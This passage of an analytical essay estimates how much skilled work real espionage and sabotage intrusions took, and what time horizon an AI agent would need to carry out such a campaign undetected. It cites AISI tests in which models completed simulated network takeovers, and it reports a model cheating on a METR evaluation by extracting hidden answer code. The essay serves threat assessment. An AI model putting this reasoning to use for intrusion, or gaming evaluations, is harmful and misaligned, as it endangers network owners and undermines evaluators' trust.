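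The advisory describes preparations for an attack that had not happened. Shutting down a water or power system could take more skilled work than maintaining access for five years, so the low share of active work applies only to the preparations.

### Collecting information from SolarWinds' customers

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor their networks. Intruders whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in an Orion update, which customers then installed.

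According to a timeline SolarWinds published in January 2021, the intruders had access by 4 September 2019, and from 12 September to 4 November they tested whether they could insert code into its Orion software. They built the real backdoor on 20 February 2020, and customers could download it from 26 March. On 4 June the intruders removed their tools from the machines that SolarWinds used to build Orion. The company learned of the attack on 12 December, 465 days after the first known access. It later found signs of reconnaissance from January 2019, which would add about eight months.

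No dated activity falls in the 108 days between the end of the test and 20 February. The intruders probably spent part of that time writing the backdoor on their own machines.

From March the intruders turned to the customers. About 18,000 organisations received the update, but the White House counted only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders then broke into. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. Microsoft (2021), in *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation*, estimated that the operators then spent about a month choosing victims and preparing tools for them. Hands-on-keyboard work in the victims' networks probably began as early as May.

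These intruders could therefore have been in a customer's network through Orion for at most 261 days, although the campaign took 465. The operators also divided their time during those 261 days among more than 100 victims. Some of the campaign's length doesn't reflect difficulty, because a spy reading a ministry's email has reason to stay as long as officials keep writing it.

The campaign's total labour is very uncertain. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told CBS in February 2021 that the company's engineers thought more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack, but he didn't say how many hours they worked. A thousand people would work 40,000 hours in a week and about two million in a year. Microsoft also had no way to count the people behind the attack, so it inferred the figure from the attack itself.

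### Preparing to cut the power

On 23 December 2015, intruders took remote control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. According to a US government alert from February 2016, the attacks on the companies came within 30 minutes of each other. Engineers restored power within hours by operating equipment manually.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the electricity industry's information-sharing centre and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that the intruders had been inside for at least six months before the attack. It describes their greatest strength as their capacity for long reconnaissance, rather than their tools or technical expertise. They had to learn three different control systems and coordinate several operators. They also wrote software to disable equipment at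 substations, and had probably tested it on similar equipment of their own.

If the December attack took two hours, it filled less than 0.05% of the six-month campaign. The preparation matters far more for estimating labour, but public accounts give few dates between the phishing emails of spring 2015 and the attack.

| Campaign | Elapsed time | Known active periods | Gaps | Hidden labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
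| Volt Typhoon (keeping access) | At least 5 years at some victims | Early exploration, then repeat visits | Probably months between some visits | Studying victims in advance; maintaining the hijacked routers that disguised its traffic |
| SolarWinds (collecting information) | 465 days | Code test, September to November 2019; backdoor built in February 2020; work in customers' networks from about May | 108 days, probably spent partly on development | Writing the backdoor; choosing victims; reading stolen data |
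| Ukraine (preparing a final act) | At least 6 months | Deceptive emails in spring 2015; attack on 23 December | Mostly unknown | Learning three control systems; writing and testing software |

Volt Typhoon is the only case where the gaps look mainly like waiting. In the other two, an analyst with only the victims' logs could easily mistake months of development for idleness.

### An intruder on paper

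None of these three cases includes a record of the operators' hours, but a much older intrusion comes closer. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California discovered an intruder in August 1986 and let him stay so that it could trace him. Printers and computers attached to the incoming lines recorded virtually every session. Over the next ten months the intruder, connecting from Germany, tried to enter about 450 computers and got into more than 30. Many belonged to the US military or its contractors.

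The intruder seldom connected for more than a few minutes at a time, so telephone technicians could trace him only as far as a German city. To keep him on the line, the laboratory planted fake documents about missile-defence research, and he spent more than an hour reading them while the technicians finished the trace.

Stoll gives no total for the sessions or the hours, but the number of targets allows a rough estimate. If the intruder spent five minutes on each of the 450 computers and another hour in each of 30 that he entered, the total would be 67.5 hours, or 0.9% of ten months. At 15 minutes per attempt and five hours per computer entered, it would be 262.5 hours, or 3.6%. These times are invented, but the higher ones seem generous because he usually left so quickly and half of the computers were unavailable when he tried them.

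Most of the intruder's activity came around noon in California, which is nine in the evening in Germany. This suggests that he worked outside office hours. He may have had a job or studies during the day, which could explain some of the campaign's length.

The intruder could stay away for months and still get back in. He created an account on one computer, left it untouched for six months and then used it to enter other machines. On another, he hid several programs that gave him administrator privileges. They still worked when he returned almost a year later, even though the administrators had since fixed the flaw he first used. Stoll chose to report these two successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often old access fails, but they show that access can last almost a year without constant attention.

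The laboratory's printouts did not record all of the work. The intruder copied files of encrypted passwords to his own computer, and within a week he returned with correct passwords for new accounts. Software would have done most of the guessing. A few months after he read the fake documents, somebody in the United States wrote to the laboratory asking for more of the material mentioned in them, so at least one other person was apparently using what he stole.

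The case also somewhat supports the view that staying hidden is difficult. The intruder checked who was logged in whenever he connected, and left quickly if he saw a system manager. He also regularly searched the staff's email for signs that they had noticed him. But the staff discussed him by telephone and planted false emails to reassure him, so for ten months he did not know he had been detected. More time spent monitoring might not have helped, because the evidence he needed was not on the network.

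### APT1's logins

In *APT1* (2013), Mandiant traced intrusions at 141 organisations over seven years to a group in Shanghai, which it believed was a unit of the Chinese army. The group kept access for an average of 356 days at the 91 victims where Mandiant could measure the whole period. The longest intrusion lasted 1,764 days, or almost five years. The group "periodically" returned to each network over months or years to steal more.

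Between January 2011 and January 2013, Mandiant confirmed 1,905 occasions on which members of the group logged in by remote desktop to their own attack infrastructure, the intermediate machines from which they reached their victims. This total isn't the session count needed to estimate working hours, because one login might have served several victims or none.

The 1,905 logins are also far too few to represent all of the group's work. If each lasted an hour, they would add up to about half of one full-time job over two years. At eight hours each, they would keep fewer than four people busy, but Mandiant estimated that the group had at least dozens of operators, and possibly hundreds. Mandiant thought it had seen only a small fraction of the group's activity, so dividing the logins by the number of victims would give a meaningless figure.

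The group's workload helps explain why the intrusions lasted so long. If the 356-day average holds for all 141 victims, the group had access to an average of about 20 networks at once over the seven years (141 × 356 ÷ 2,555). In January 2011 alone, it broke into at least 17 new ones. An operator with 20 networks can spend an average of only two hours of a 40-hour week on each.

Unattended transfers may account for more of the time. The group took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months. Copying that much data continuously at 10 megabits a second would take about 60 days, with hardly any human work.

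In another case, the group stole from a wholesale company for two and a half years and repeatedly opened the email accounts of its chief executive and its top lawyer. During that time, according to news reports, China negotiated a large price cut with the company. Mandiant acknowledges that this could be a coincidence. If it was not, the intruders stayed because the negotiations continued, and a more skilled team could not have finished in a week.

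Still, somebody had to be available at short notice. When one recipient of a deceptive email replied that he wasn't sure it was genuine, a member of the group answered within 20 minutes that it was. Mandiant also inferred that a large staff supported the operators, including linguists, malware authors, and specialists who turned requests for information into tasks for the operators. Developers had been releasing new versions of one backdoor family for more than six years. Counting only the operators would miss most of these people.

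### Charming Kitten's work reports

In October 2025, internal documents attributed to the Iranian espionage group Charming Kitten appeared on GitHub. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes monthly reviews in which operators listed their hours and completed tasks, and characterises the unit as driven by quotas. The leak's origin was not immediately clear, according to Iran International's *Charming Kitten exposed*. The security company CloudSEK has high confidence that the documents are genuine but warns that some elements remain unverified.

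The recorded hours vary widely. In CloudSEK's summary, one penetration tester reported 44 hours in a month and another reported 55. A specialist in routers and other network equipment reported 150. One technical operator's timesheets show more than 202 hours a month, well above normal full-time hours.

The two penetration testers' reports give a rough upper limit on the work per target. The testers reported a total of 99 hours on five named Israeli websites, an attack on more than 580 modems, and other tasks such as writing tools. Even if the websites took all of that time, they would average under 20 hours each. That is near the low end of the ransomware estimates, but breaking into a website is usually a smaller job than taking over a company's network. The testers may also have worked part-time or left some of their work out of the reports.

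The leak also covers a long intrusion, in which an operator or team took control of the network of Qistas, a legal-services company, kept access and stole more than 74 gigabytes of data. Hours are available for the short attacks, but CloudSEK gives none for this one, so the leak cannot show whether long espionage takes more work than ransomware.

The earlier estimates for Conti and Black Basta treated all working time as time spent on intrusions, but one Charming Kitten member recorded 180 hours of attendance in a month and only 150 hours of operational work. If the same ratio held at Conti, the middle estimate of 102 hours per network would fall to 85. But he mainly ran social media campaigns and built websites to deceive targets, so his ratio may not apply to people who break into networks.

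A malware developer's reports record at least 26 hours of work over about 11 days, some of it on a remote-control program and a practice network for testing it. Like Conti's written procedures, such reports would help a new operator take over, although they probably leave out a lot that an experienced operator remembers.

### What authorised attackers need

Some organisations pay red teams to imitate real attackers and break into their networks. A red team has a contract and a schedule, so its labour should be easier to estimate than a spy's.

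TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for such tests at financial institutions, originally allowed about five weeks for gathering intelligence on the target and 10 to 12 weeks for the attack. The EU's 2025 rules for the most important financial firms require at least 12 weeks of active testing, and an external team must include a manager and at least two testers. If a team of three worked 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, each member would work 480 of the 2,016 elapsed hours, or about 24%, for a total of 1,440 person-hours.

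The rules also require at least three scenarios, so each scenario averages about 480 person-hours. That is more than twice the highest estimate for Conti, and banks are better defended than most ransomware victims. But the figure is an estimate of paid time, not a measurement of work inside the network. The testers spend some of the 12 weeks preparing tools and waiting for an employee to respond to an email, and they may have other clients.

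A 12-week test can also make an attack look easier than it is. When the testers get stuck, the few insiders who know about the exercise can give them a "leg-up", such as a working account, so they can move on to the next stage. The framework allows this because real attackers have more time than testers. A spy without such help would have to find another way in or wait for an opportunity, and a test that uses a leg-up doesn't show how much of that extra time would be spent working rather than waiting.

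In July 2024, CISA published a report on an exercise in which its red team broke into a federal agency and went unnoticed for about five months. The team first entered through an unpatched system but could not reach the agency's Windows network from there. It got into that network separately, through a deceptive email. The report is useful for its sequence of failures and successes, but it doesn't include staffing or hours, so it doesn't show how much of the five months was active work.

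### The argument that slow means difficult

*The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, argues that hackers have to give up speed to get results. They work secretly inside a system that somebody else designed and controls, so they need time to find its flaws and learn how it behaves. A larger effect usually requires deeper access, which takes longer and increases the risk of discovery. If they hurry, they may lose control, so that the attack fails or does damage they didn't intend. Improving speed, intensity or control therefore tends to make the other two worse.

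Maschmeyer tests the argument on Russian operations against Ukraine. He estimates that the 2015 power cut, which lasted only hours, took about 19 months to prepare. Investigators could confirm only six months of activity inside the network. A second attack, in December 2016, took about 31 months to prepare and cut part of Kyiv's power for about an hour. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, did far more damage, but its makers could not contain it, and it hit companies around the world, including Russian ones.

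If Maschmeyer is right, the months before a sabotage attack are a sign of difficulty. That difficulty could come from learning the control system or from staying unnoticed, and AI would affect the two differently. Learning a control system is mostly labour, so an AI that reads manuals faster than people could shorten it. Staying unnoticed limits how much an intruder can do in a week, however fast they think, and an AI attacker that rushed through the same steps in three days might get caught. The Ukrainian cases do not show how much of the 19 months was due to each, so we cannot tell from them how much of that time an AI attacker would still need.

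The political scientist Rebecca Slayton uses cost to gauge how difficult cyber operations are. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), she estimated what each side spent over Stuxnet, the worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, and concluded that it very likely cost the attackers much more than the defenders. Skilled people and the organisations that manage them are expensive, so buying or copying a tool does not give an attacker the same ability.

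The security company Symantec estimated in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that Stuxnet might have needed five to ten core developers for six months, not counting managers or quality testers. At 167 hours a month, that is about 5,000 to 10,000 person-hours. Even the lower figure is nearly 25 times the highest estimate for a Conti intrusion. Symantec's estimate also leaves out the work of obtaining and running centrifuges like Iran's to test the worm on, which the New York Times reported that Israel had done.

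### Work outside the victim's network

A proponent of the sparse-work view can accept all of these hours and reply that most were spent developing software outside the victim's network. Developers there can stop for the night, save their work in files, and test and fix it without a defender watching. A manager can also divide the work, so each of Stuxnet's core developers would have worked only about 1,000 hours over six months. An AI attacker could finish its tools before it entered the network, and then would need only short visits.

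This is a good argument against treating a two-year campaign as a two-year task, but a weaker argument that the task is small. The 5,000 hours of work outside the victim's network still have to be done, and even one developer's 1,000 hours is more than 60 times the task length at which METR considers its measurements reliable. An attacker that could buy or reuse the tools would avoid much of the labour, as ransomware affiliates do, but nobody sells tools tested on one particular power company's equipment.

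Development and intrusion often depended on each other in these campaigns, though the reply also assumes they are separate. The SolarWinds intruders tested their method inside the company before they built the backdoor. In Ukraine, the attackers needed to know which equipment the distributors used before they could write software to disable it. Each discovery in the network changed the development work outside it, and the network might have changed again by the time the attackers brought in a new tool. If a developer needs ten such facts, and needs the previous tool to find each one, the work cannot start with a complete specification. The attacker has to follow the same plan over ten returns to the network, and a mistaken belief formed on the second may not cause a failure until the tenth.

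## From working hours to the coherence an AI attacker would need

Working hours are of little use for judging an AI attacker without a rule for how its chance of success falls as a task gets longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford suggested the simplest such rule, which is that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute a person would need to do the task. An agent is an AI system that acts through software, reads the results and decides what to do next.

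### A constant rate of failure

Under Ord's rule, success declines with task length in the way a radioactive sample decays. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of *h* hours, its chance of completing a task of *t* working hours is

2^(−t/h)

The agent completes half the tasks *h* hours long, a quarter of those twice as long and a sixteenth of those four times as long. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

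We would expect a constant rate if a long task were a chain of smaller ones and failing any of them ruined the whole. Ord found that the resulting curve fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from their mistakes. He did not claim that the rate was exactly constant, or that the rule would hold for other kinds of task.

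Under this rule, the tasks an agent can do get much shorter as the required success rate rises. An agent can do tasks about a third as long as its horizon with 80% success, a seventh as long with 90% success and a seventieth as long with 99% success. With a 16-hour horizon, those lengths are roughly five hours, two and a half hours and 14 minutes.

### A 90-day campaign with 60 hours of work

Suppose an intrusion lasts 90 days and requires 60 hours of skilled work, and the attacker is an AI agent with a 16-hour horizon. The 90 days and 60 hours are invented, but 16 hours is the point above which METR called its measurements unreliable. The agent's chance of completing the work is 2^(−60/16), or about 7%.

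An analyst who assumed eight hours of work every weekday would count about 514 hours. For that many hours, the same formula puts the chance of success at about one in five billion, so overestimating the hours makes an unlikely success look practically impossible.

Splitting the work into sessions does not by itself change the agent's chance of finishing. If the 60 hours consist of 15 four-hour sessions, the agent has a 2^(−4/16), or 84%, chance of completing each one, and a 0.84^15, or again about 7%, chance of completing all 15.

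The agent's odds improve a great deal, though, if it can repeat a session that went wrong. Suppose a failed session does no harm, and the agent gets one more try with an independent 84% chance of success. Both tries then fail only about 2.5% of the time, and the chance of getting through all 15 sessions rises to 68%.

The agent also has to stay undetected. If the defenders have a 1% chance of discovering it each day, it survives 90 days with probability 0.99^90, or about 40%. Multiplying 68% by 40% gives an overall chance of about 28%.

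The calculation has separate terms for working hours, recoverability and exposure. Working hours determine how much the attacker has to get right, and recoverability determines whether an error ends the campaign. Only exposure depends on the 90 days, and it would apply equally to an intruder who did nothing in that time.

An analyst can also work backwards from a target chance of success to the horizon an attacker would need. The table does not account for discovery.

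| Chance of completing the 60 hours | Horizon needed with no retries | Horizon needed with one retry per four-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 186 hours | 21 hours |
| 90% | 395 hours | 32 hours |

Allowing one harmless retry per session cuts the required horizon to a fifth at 50% success and to less than a tenth at 90%. In a forecast, that reduction is equivalent to more than a year of progress. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 60-hour one would take about 13 months at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported, or under eight months at a four-month doubling time.

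### Other curves through the same data

METR uses a different curve, which falls more slowly on long tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes it as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls. If β is 1, an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. That is close to METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59. For the invented campaign, the curve gives 1 / (1 + 60/16), or 21%, three times Ord's figure. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the original METR study, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At six times, the chance for 60 hours would be 26%.

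Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as a task continues. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, 2^(−(t/h)^k), where a *k* of 1 gives the constant rate and a lower *k* gives a falling one. His estimates of *k* for AI systems were all below 1, mostly around 0.6, and hardly changed as the systems improved. For people, *k* was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an AI system would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

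The next table applies all three curves to the campaign, with a horizon of 16 hours, β = 1 and *k* = 0.6.

| Curve | 60 hours in one run | 514 hours in one run | 15 fresh sessions, no retries | 15 fresh sessions, one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 7% | practically 0 | 7% | 68% |
| Weibull | 22% | 0.4% | 1% | 35% |
| METR's curve | 21% | 3% | 4% | 54% |

In the two lower rows, splitting the work makes failure more likely. The failure rate is highest at the start of a task, and an agent that starts afresh 15 times goes through that period 15 times. An agent that kept everything it had learned would avoid this penalty, since its later sessions would continue one long task. So if failure rates do fall during a task, gaps in the work will hurt an attacker unless it can resume well.

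Researchers disagree about whether the rates really fall. Zhao argues that data like METR's can't settle the question because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 64 hours on the rest, and never gets better or worse during a task. It will complete 50% of 12-hour tasks and 26% of 60-hour tasks, whereas a constant rate with a 12-hour half-life would give only 3% at 60 hours. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it goes on, but the pattern arises because it fails the hard tasks early. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

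Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the explanations. Zhao analyzed the repeated runs in METR's public data. For five leading models in METR's first task suite, the results were evidence against a falling rate, given several assumptions that can't be checked with the data. For the second suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The first suite's result could mean that the rate rises during a task, or just that human working time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

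An attacker would behave differently depending on which explanation is right. If the 22% comes from a mixture of easy and hard networks, the agent will finish in most of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones. A ransomware crew could drop the hard networks, but a spy ordered to enter a particular ministry could not switch targets.

The curves differ most at very high reliability. The length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's, and Ord says the data don't show which curve is right. That length would matter to a saboteur who gets only one chance to cut the power.

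### How well anyone knows the horizon

The choice of curve may matter less than the value of *h*. METR added its 16-hour warning in May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In January, METR (2026) had already acknowledged that its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and researchers need such tasks to see where a model's ability ends.

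Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out how uncertain METR's time-horizon estimates had become. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. Under the constant-rate rule, the model's chance of completing 60 hours of work would be about 3% at the central estimate, one in 4,000 at the bottom of the interval and 53% at the top. Reconstructing an incident timeline more carefully would not compensate for that uncertainty.

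Cheating makes the measurements less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR found that the resulting horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. An attacker's job is often to find an unintended way to the goal, so a run that METR has good reason to disqualify might still be evidence of offensive ability.

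On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 16-hour warning applies to the older set, so forecasters should no longer treat it as a permanent limit on what METR can measure. It is also not an estimate of what the best current systems can do.

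### When a second try helps

The jump from 7% to 68% in the worked example rests on two words, "harmless" and "independent", and both are doubtful.

METR's runs show that real retries are far from independent. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks, it would complete half of all the tasks on the first try. A second try would raise that to 75% if retries were independent, but with this mixture it raises it only to 58%, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails. Zhao cites a similar finding by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that repeated runs agreed completely in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

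However, METR starts every run from the same point, and the model has no knowledge of earlier runs. An intruder can examine why an attempt failed and try something else, so its second attempt could be better than the first. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by an older and a newer model and found that the newer one was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

The other doubt is that a wrong command, harmless in a practice task, can set off an alarm in a victim's network or break the machine that the intruder was using. If half of all failed sessions in the example ended the campaign and the agent could retry only the other half, its chance of finishing would drop from 68% to 23%, before counting the daily risk of discovery. The final act of a sabotage campaign may allow no retry.

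Any estimate of how easily an AI attacker can recover from mistakes therefore has to be based on the kind of intrusion. An agent searching files it has already copied to its own machines can start again as often as needed. When it tries a stolen password, it may get two or three attempts before the account locks.

### Picking up the work after a gap

The sparse-work answer depends on an intruder being able to leave for three weeks and resume with little difficulty. To do that, the intruder must keep accurate notes, check what has changed since the last session, and avoid unnecessary actions.

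AI agents need notes even when they work without a break. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task overflows it, the surrounding software has to drop or condense the older text, and the agent then continues from a summary, much as it would after a gap. Several agents built for authorised security testing already work this way. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes one that keeps a tree of its tasks to avoid losing its place, and another that alternates between summarising and acting.

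This favours the sparse-work answer. A person forgets things over a three-week gap, but a longer gap doesn't make remembering any harder for an AI agent, because its saved files stay the same.

The network keeps changing, though. Suppose an intruder holds ten passwords, and the victim's staff change each one every 90 days, on dates the intruder doesn't know. The chance that all ten still work is about 89% after one day and about 16% after 15 days, the longest gap in the Lunar Spider intrusion. Administrators may also have fixed the flaw that let the intruder in, or begun watching the account. The notes will almost certainly contain something out of date, and an agent that trusts them will act on it.

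Checking first usually solves the problem and takes minutes rather than days. The Volt Typhoon intruders seem to have done this for years, and some of the access that Stoll's intruder left behind lasted almost a year without any checks.

An error in the notes is worse than an outdated fact, because the agent may have no reason to check it. If the agent wrongly records on its second visit that a server is unmonitored, every later session starts with that error. So does a retry, which may therefore fail for the same reason instead of giving the agent an independent second chance.

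We can roughly estimate the effect of gaps between sessions by including the chance that the agent resumes successfully after each one. Fifteen sessions involve 14 resumptions. If each has a 98% chance of going well, all of them do so 75% of the time, and the overall chance of success in the worked example falls from 28% to 21%. At 95% per resumption, it falls to 13%. The size of the drop depends on how many gaps there are and how well the agent handles them. The formula gives the same result for 14 gaps of a day and 14 gaps of a week, unless the longer gaps make each resumption less reliable.

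### Experiments with long-running agents

Business simulations come closest to testing this kind of work, because the agent has to return to the same situation repeatedly. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a small daily fee, ordered stock from suppliers by email, set prices and collected the takings. These steps are easy individually, but the challenge was to keep doing them sensibly over runs of more than 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

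Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 over five runs, while a person who tried the same task ended with about $840. But the model's worst run finished below the starting $500, and every model in the study had runs that went wrong. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. Some assumed that goods had arrived because the delivery date had come, tried to stock the machine with them, and when that failed, behaved increasingly strangely and rarely recovered.

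Those failures are directly relevant to an AI intruder. The agent's notes had the correct delivery date, but it failed because it didn't check whether the delivery had happened. The researchers found no clear link between the failures and when an agent's context window filled up, so more memory alone might not have prevented them. The high average and very poor worst case fit a system that can stay coherent for a long time but can't recover once it loses coherence.

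These were models from early 2025, and newer ones do much better. In a later version of the test, which simulates a full year, Gemini 3 Pro started with the same $500 and finished with an average of almost $5,500. However, the simulated year takes far less than a real year to run, and the simulated suppliers and customers were not trying to detect an intruder.

Agents can also drift from their goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal in a simulated trading environment and then pressured them towards a competing one. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some degree, and they became more likely to copy patterns in the earlier text as it grew longer. This is mildly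 encouraging for an attacker working in short sessions, because each session can begin with the goal restated and little earlier text to copy.

A less familiar weakness is that models are poor at keeping track of elapsed time. Unless the software supplies the date, a model can't tell whether three seconds or three weeks have passed since the last message. Supplying the date is easy, but the model also has to act on it. Cheng, Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether agents would look something up again after a delay when people thought they should. Even with time stamps on the messages, no model scored above about 65% for agreement with people. An intruder with that weakness might rely on a three-week-old list of administrators, or waste effort and risk discovery by rechecking something it had read a minute earlier. Requiring certain checks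 at the start of every session would avoid much of this trouble.

Researchers have studied restraint less. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as a survival problem, as Ord did with failure. It gives agents up to 20 steps and measures how long each holds off before taking an action that ends the episode. The method would suit testing an intruder that has to check a network and then leave it alone, but 20 steps is short compared with months of checks in which the right response is nearly always to do nothing.

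OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which covers the company's own research in the period to October 2026, offers some evidence about monitoring in real work. Agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but at only 35% of tasks that involved launching them. Watching for a change and reporting it seems to be one of the easier jobs to hand over to an AI, at least when nobody is trying to deceive it.

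### What speed can shorten

If human habits accounted for most of the 90 days, an AI attacker would not need that long. It doesn't sleep or take holidays, and an operation with enough computing power could run a separate copy for each victim instead of putting victims in a queue. It would probably also work faster than a person. At four times human speed, 60 hours of work would take 15 hours.

If the whole campaign then fitted into two days, a 1% daily chance of discovery would reduce the attacker's 68% only slightly. The example would therefore have overstated the difficulty by assuming that the AI had to wait as long as a human crew.

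How much an attacker gains by finishing sooner depends on what causes discovery. A flat daily rate makes sense if the danger comes from routine audits or a chance repair. If it comes from the intruder's own actions, a risk of about 6% per session would produce the same 40% chance of staying hidden over 15 sessions, and finishing them sooner would not improve that chance. Haste could even lower it, as Maschmeyer argues. The real risk probably comes from both sources, so a faster attacker would gain something, but less than if the risk followed a flat daily rate.

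An AI also cannot speed up events in the victim's network, such as an administrator logging in or next month's emails arriving. When a campaign depends on such events, working faster adds idle time instead of ending the campaign sooner, so the attacker depends more on resuming its work well after each wait.

### Clean tasks and live networks

All of these calculations treat an hour of intrusion as equal to an hour of METR's tasks, which are tidier. METR gives its agents clear instructions and scores the results with software. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled in "messier" settings, where they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they needed. Intrusion has both features. Nobody tells the intruder that it has found the right server, and defenders who do not react may have noticed nothing or may be watching.

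Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes much further, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or endanger society. That seems too strong, since a system that can't finish a tidy eight-hour task is unlikely to manage an untidy one. But his objections draw on differences between the tasks and real work that METR itself listed, and two matter particularly for intrusions. None of the original tasks involved other agents, whereas an intruder faces defenders who respond. Very few penalized mistakes, so an agent could score well by trying things until one worked.

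The intruder's hours may also be a poor match for METR's human times. METR's testers come to each task with little or no background, like a new contractor. A human intruder starts that way too, but by the tenth session they know the network well, and an hour of their work might take a newcomer three. An AI agent that resumes from sparse notes starts each session as a newcomer, so 60 hours in the timeline could correspond to considerably more than 60 hours on METR's scale.

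METR's November assessment gives another reason to be cautious about AI models' judgement. According to Newsroom America, models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a quiet network is safe to enter is a different kind of judgement, but like those tasks, it has no answer that a program can mark as correct.

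Data from real work suggest how much this could matter. OpenAI estimated that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those taking four to eight. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks, the constant-rate rule gives a horizon of about 2.7 hours from the first figure and 4 hours from the second. With a four-hour horizon, the agent in the worked example would have a 50% chance of completing each session. Its chance of finishing all 15 sessions would be about one in 33,000 without retries and a little over 1% with them, down from 7% and 68%.

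The same data show progress, but slower than METR's recent trend. The success rates were 23% and 13% in March, so the implied horizons almost doubled in about seven months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's figures that forecasters have greatly overestimated the length of real tasks AI can do, and that the gap is widening.

OpenAI's tasks are not intrusions either. Many of them require research skills that an intruder doesn't need, and the success rate ranged from 25% to 79% across the kinds of work OpenAI singled out. An attacker can also choose a badly defended victim, while a researcher usually can't choose an easy problem. A 16-hour horizon is probably too generous for a closely watched network, and a four-hour horizon is probably too strict for a neglected one. Records of what AI agents have done inside networks are a better guide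 to where an attacker would fall between the two.

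## Time records from AI-run intrusions and cyber tests

AI systems have broken into networks in tests and at real organisations, and some of the records include times, which are measured in three ways. Human-equivalent hours are the time a skilled person would need for the same work. Machine running time is how long the AI system spent on it. Calendar time runs from the start of an operation to its end, including any gaps. An AI system might do 20 human-equivalent hours of work in five hours of running time spread over a month, so one of these figures can't be reliably estimated from another.

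### A simulated attack worth 20 hours of human work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents on a 32-step simulated attack called "The Last Ones". The agent starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and has to take over all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

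Twenty hours is near the low end of the estimates for Conti and Black Basta (17 to 204 person-hours per network) and well above the lowest estimates from victims' logs. So in a simulation, an AI system can do about as much connected work as a short ransomware intrusion seems to need.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since six successes are consistent with a true rate of about 26% to 88%. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45% chance of success, there would still be about a one in eight chance that the newer one succeeded at least three more times than the older one. But the improvement is probably real, because the newer version also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

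A system with a 60% chance of completing a 20-hour piece of work would have about a 22% chance of completing three in a row, which is the 60 hours of work in the previous section's invented campaign. This assumes no retries and no risk of discovery.

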